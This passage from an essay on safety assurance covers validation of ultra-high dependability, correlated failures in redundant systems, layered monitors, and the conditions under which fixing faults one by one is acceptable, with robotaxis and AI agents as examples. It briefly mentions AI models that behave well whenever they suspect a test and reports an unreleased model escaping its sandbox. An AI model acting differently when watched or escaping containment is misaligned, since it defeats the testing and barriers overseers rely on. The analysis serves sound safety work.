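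Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reviewed their earlier argument and found its basic message still valid, although cheap computing had made far longer simulated tests possible. The main doubt then becomes whether the simulator and the program that decides which runs pass are correct, rather than whether the test is long enough. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit. The claims an assessor can justify depend on the system and the evidence, and both change with technology.

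Redundancy is the other part of the reply. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, a vote among the versions decides each output, and each version fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than independence would imply.

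Testing can also miss a weakness that redundant components share. If joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing will probably not reveal any. Engineers who assume the components fail independently may then overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. Redundancy improves safety, but multiplying the separate failure rates cannot prove by how much.

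A more practical approach is to design the whole system so that no single program has to be extraordinarily reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to provide separate protection. In a taxi, the driving software might make a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 miles, and a simple monitor might miss one in 1,000 of those mistakes. The taxi would then fail about once in 100 million miles, although testers could check each figure with far less driving. But if the mistakes occur mainly in situations that are also hard for the monitor, and it misses one in ten, the taxi would fail about once in a million miles.

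### When gradual improvement works

A developer who relies on repeated fixing accepts that some failures will happen in use. This is reasonable when four conditions hold.

- **Failures are noticed.** Somebody detects the failure and recognises it as one. This is harder with AI models that behave well whenever they suspect a test.
- **Their harm is bounded.** The worst plausible outcome is one that the people at risk could reasonably accept.
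- **They are informative.** Engineers can work out the cause from what happened.
- **Developers can correct them before they recur widely.** The repair, or at least a restriction, reaches the fleet quickly enough.

Hard braking for a plastic bag meets all four conditions. The car records it, it rarely hurts anyone, the log shows the cause, and a few more cases before the next release would do little harm.

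For the last condition, the expected number of repeats is the failure rate multiplied by the miles the fleet drives before the repair arrives. If a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and the repair takes eight weeks, roughly as long as Waymo needed for its school-bus hotfix, a fault that occurs once in a million miles will recur about 16 times. A restriction imposed within a day would cut this to about 0.3. Restrictions therefore matter most for faults that are both fairly common and dangerous.

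The second condition does not hold when failures cause **irreversible harm**. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound describes how the failure rate falls, but every fault that engineers find this way has already caused a failure. Finding 100 faults might mean 100 dented bumpers, but if one of the faults kills a child, repairing it later does not undo the death. An AI agent can likewise delete the only copy of a file or publish private medical records. Near misses can sometimes provide the same information without the harm, but only if the fault produces them before it causes harm and somebody is looking for them.

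**Faults that affect the whole fleet at once** leave no time for correction. For example, if the software handles the loss of the mobile network badly and the network fails across a city one evening, all the taxis there could stop in the road within the same minute. Up to that evening, the fleet may have had a spotless record over hundreds of millions of miles, with none of the independent failures that the Poisson model describes. A staged rollout wouldn't help if every car had received the release months before the network failed. Each stopped taxi might be a minor nuisance, but hundreds could block ambulances on every main road.

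**Faults in the architecture** can survive any number of local repairs. A taxi whose sensors can't measure the depth of water will keep meeting floods that its latest rule doesn't cover. In the formula, one such weakness behaves like a very large number of small faults. For example, a weakness might show up in 1,000 different road layouts, each of which the fleet meets once in a billion miles. If engineers patch each layout after its first failure, they will make about 95 patches over 100 million miles and reduce the failure rate by less than 10 percent. Bishop and Bloomfield note that with infinitely many infinitely small faults, testing and correction would not change the rate.

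A long series of similar incidents with slightly different details is a reason to stop patching and look for the common weakness. Waymo's closed-lane incidents look like such a series, especially since the November recall also covers its newer hardware. But a redesign carries a greater risk of new faults than a patch does, and much of the old mileage no longer counts as evidence about the new system. A company may reasonably keep a flawed design in service while it develops another if it can keep the cars away from situations that expose the flaw.

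Defenders of gradual improvement can reply that developers can change these conditions. Containment can turn an irreversible failure into a recoverable one. A lower speed limit reduces the harm when a car fails to detect a pedestrian. An agent that can only move files to a recovery folder can't destroy them, and requiring human approval before it sends anything outside the company limits what it can leak. A simple, separate program could pull taxis off the road when the network fails, so that one mistake in the main software doesn't strand the whole fleet.

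This reply is strong when the barrier is simple. It is weaker when the system actively finds ways around the barrier, as OpenAI discovered in August 2026 when an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Developers also can't wait for a barrier to fail before improving it if that failure is the disaster they wanted to prevent. They need to verify it in advance, using the kind of design evidence that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, which is much easier for a speed limiter than for a neural network that classifies actions as dangerous or safe.

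Limited exposure is another way to restore the conditions. With 50 taxis on quiet streets, a fault that would recur 16 times in the full fleet will probably not recur before the repair, and engineers have time to study each failure. Rushby and colleagues' argument for aircraft also relies on a small start. But a small trial makes a catastrophe less likely, not less severe, so if an agent could cause unacceptable harm in a single run, even a small trial may be too dangerous without containment.

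Small fleets also can't reveal faults that appear only in a large one. Fifty taxis that lose their connection will not jam a city, so a trial of that size can't show what 3,000 would do. A company could still test part of the problem by cutting the connection to taxis on a closed site and checking whether each one gets off the road. To test the citywide effect, it would have to simulate the whole city, and it would have little to check the simulation against until a real network failure happened.
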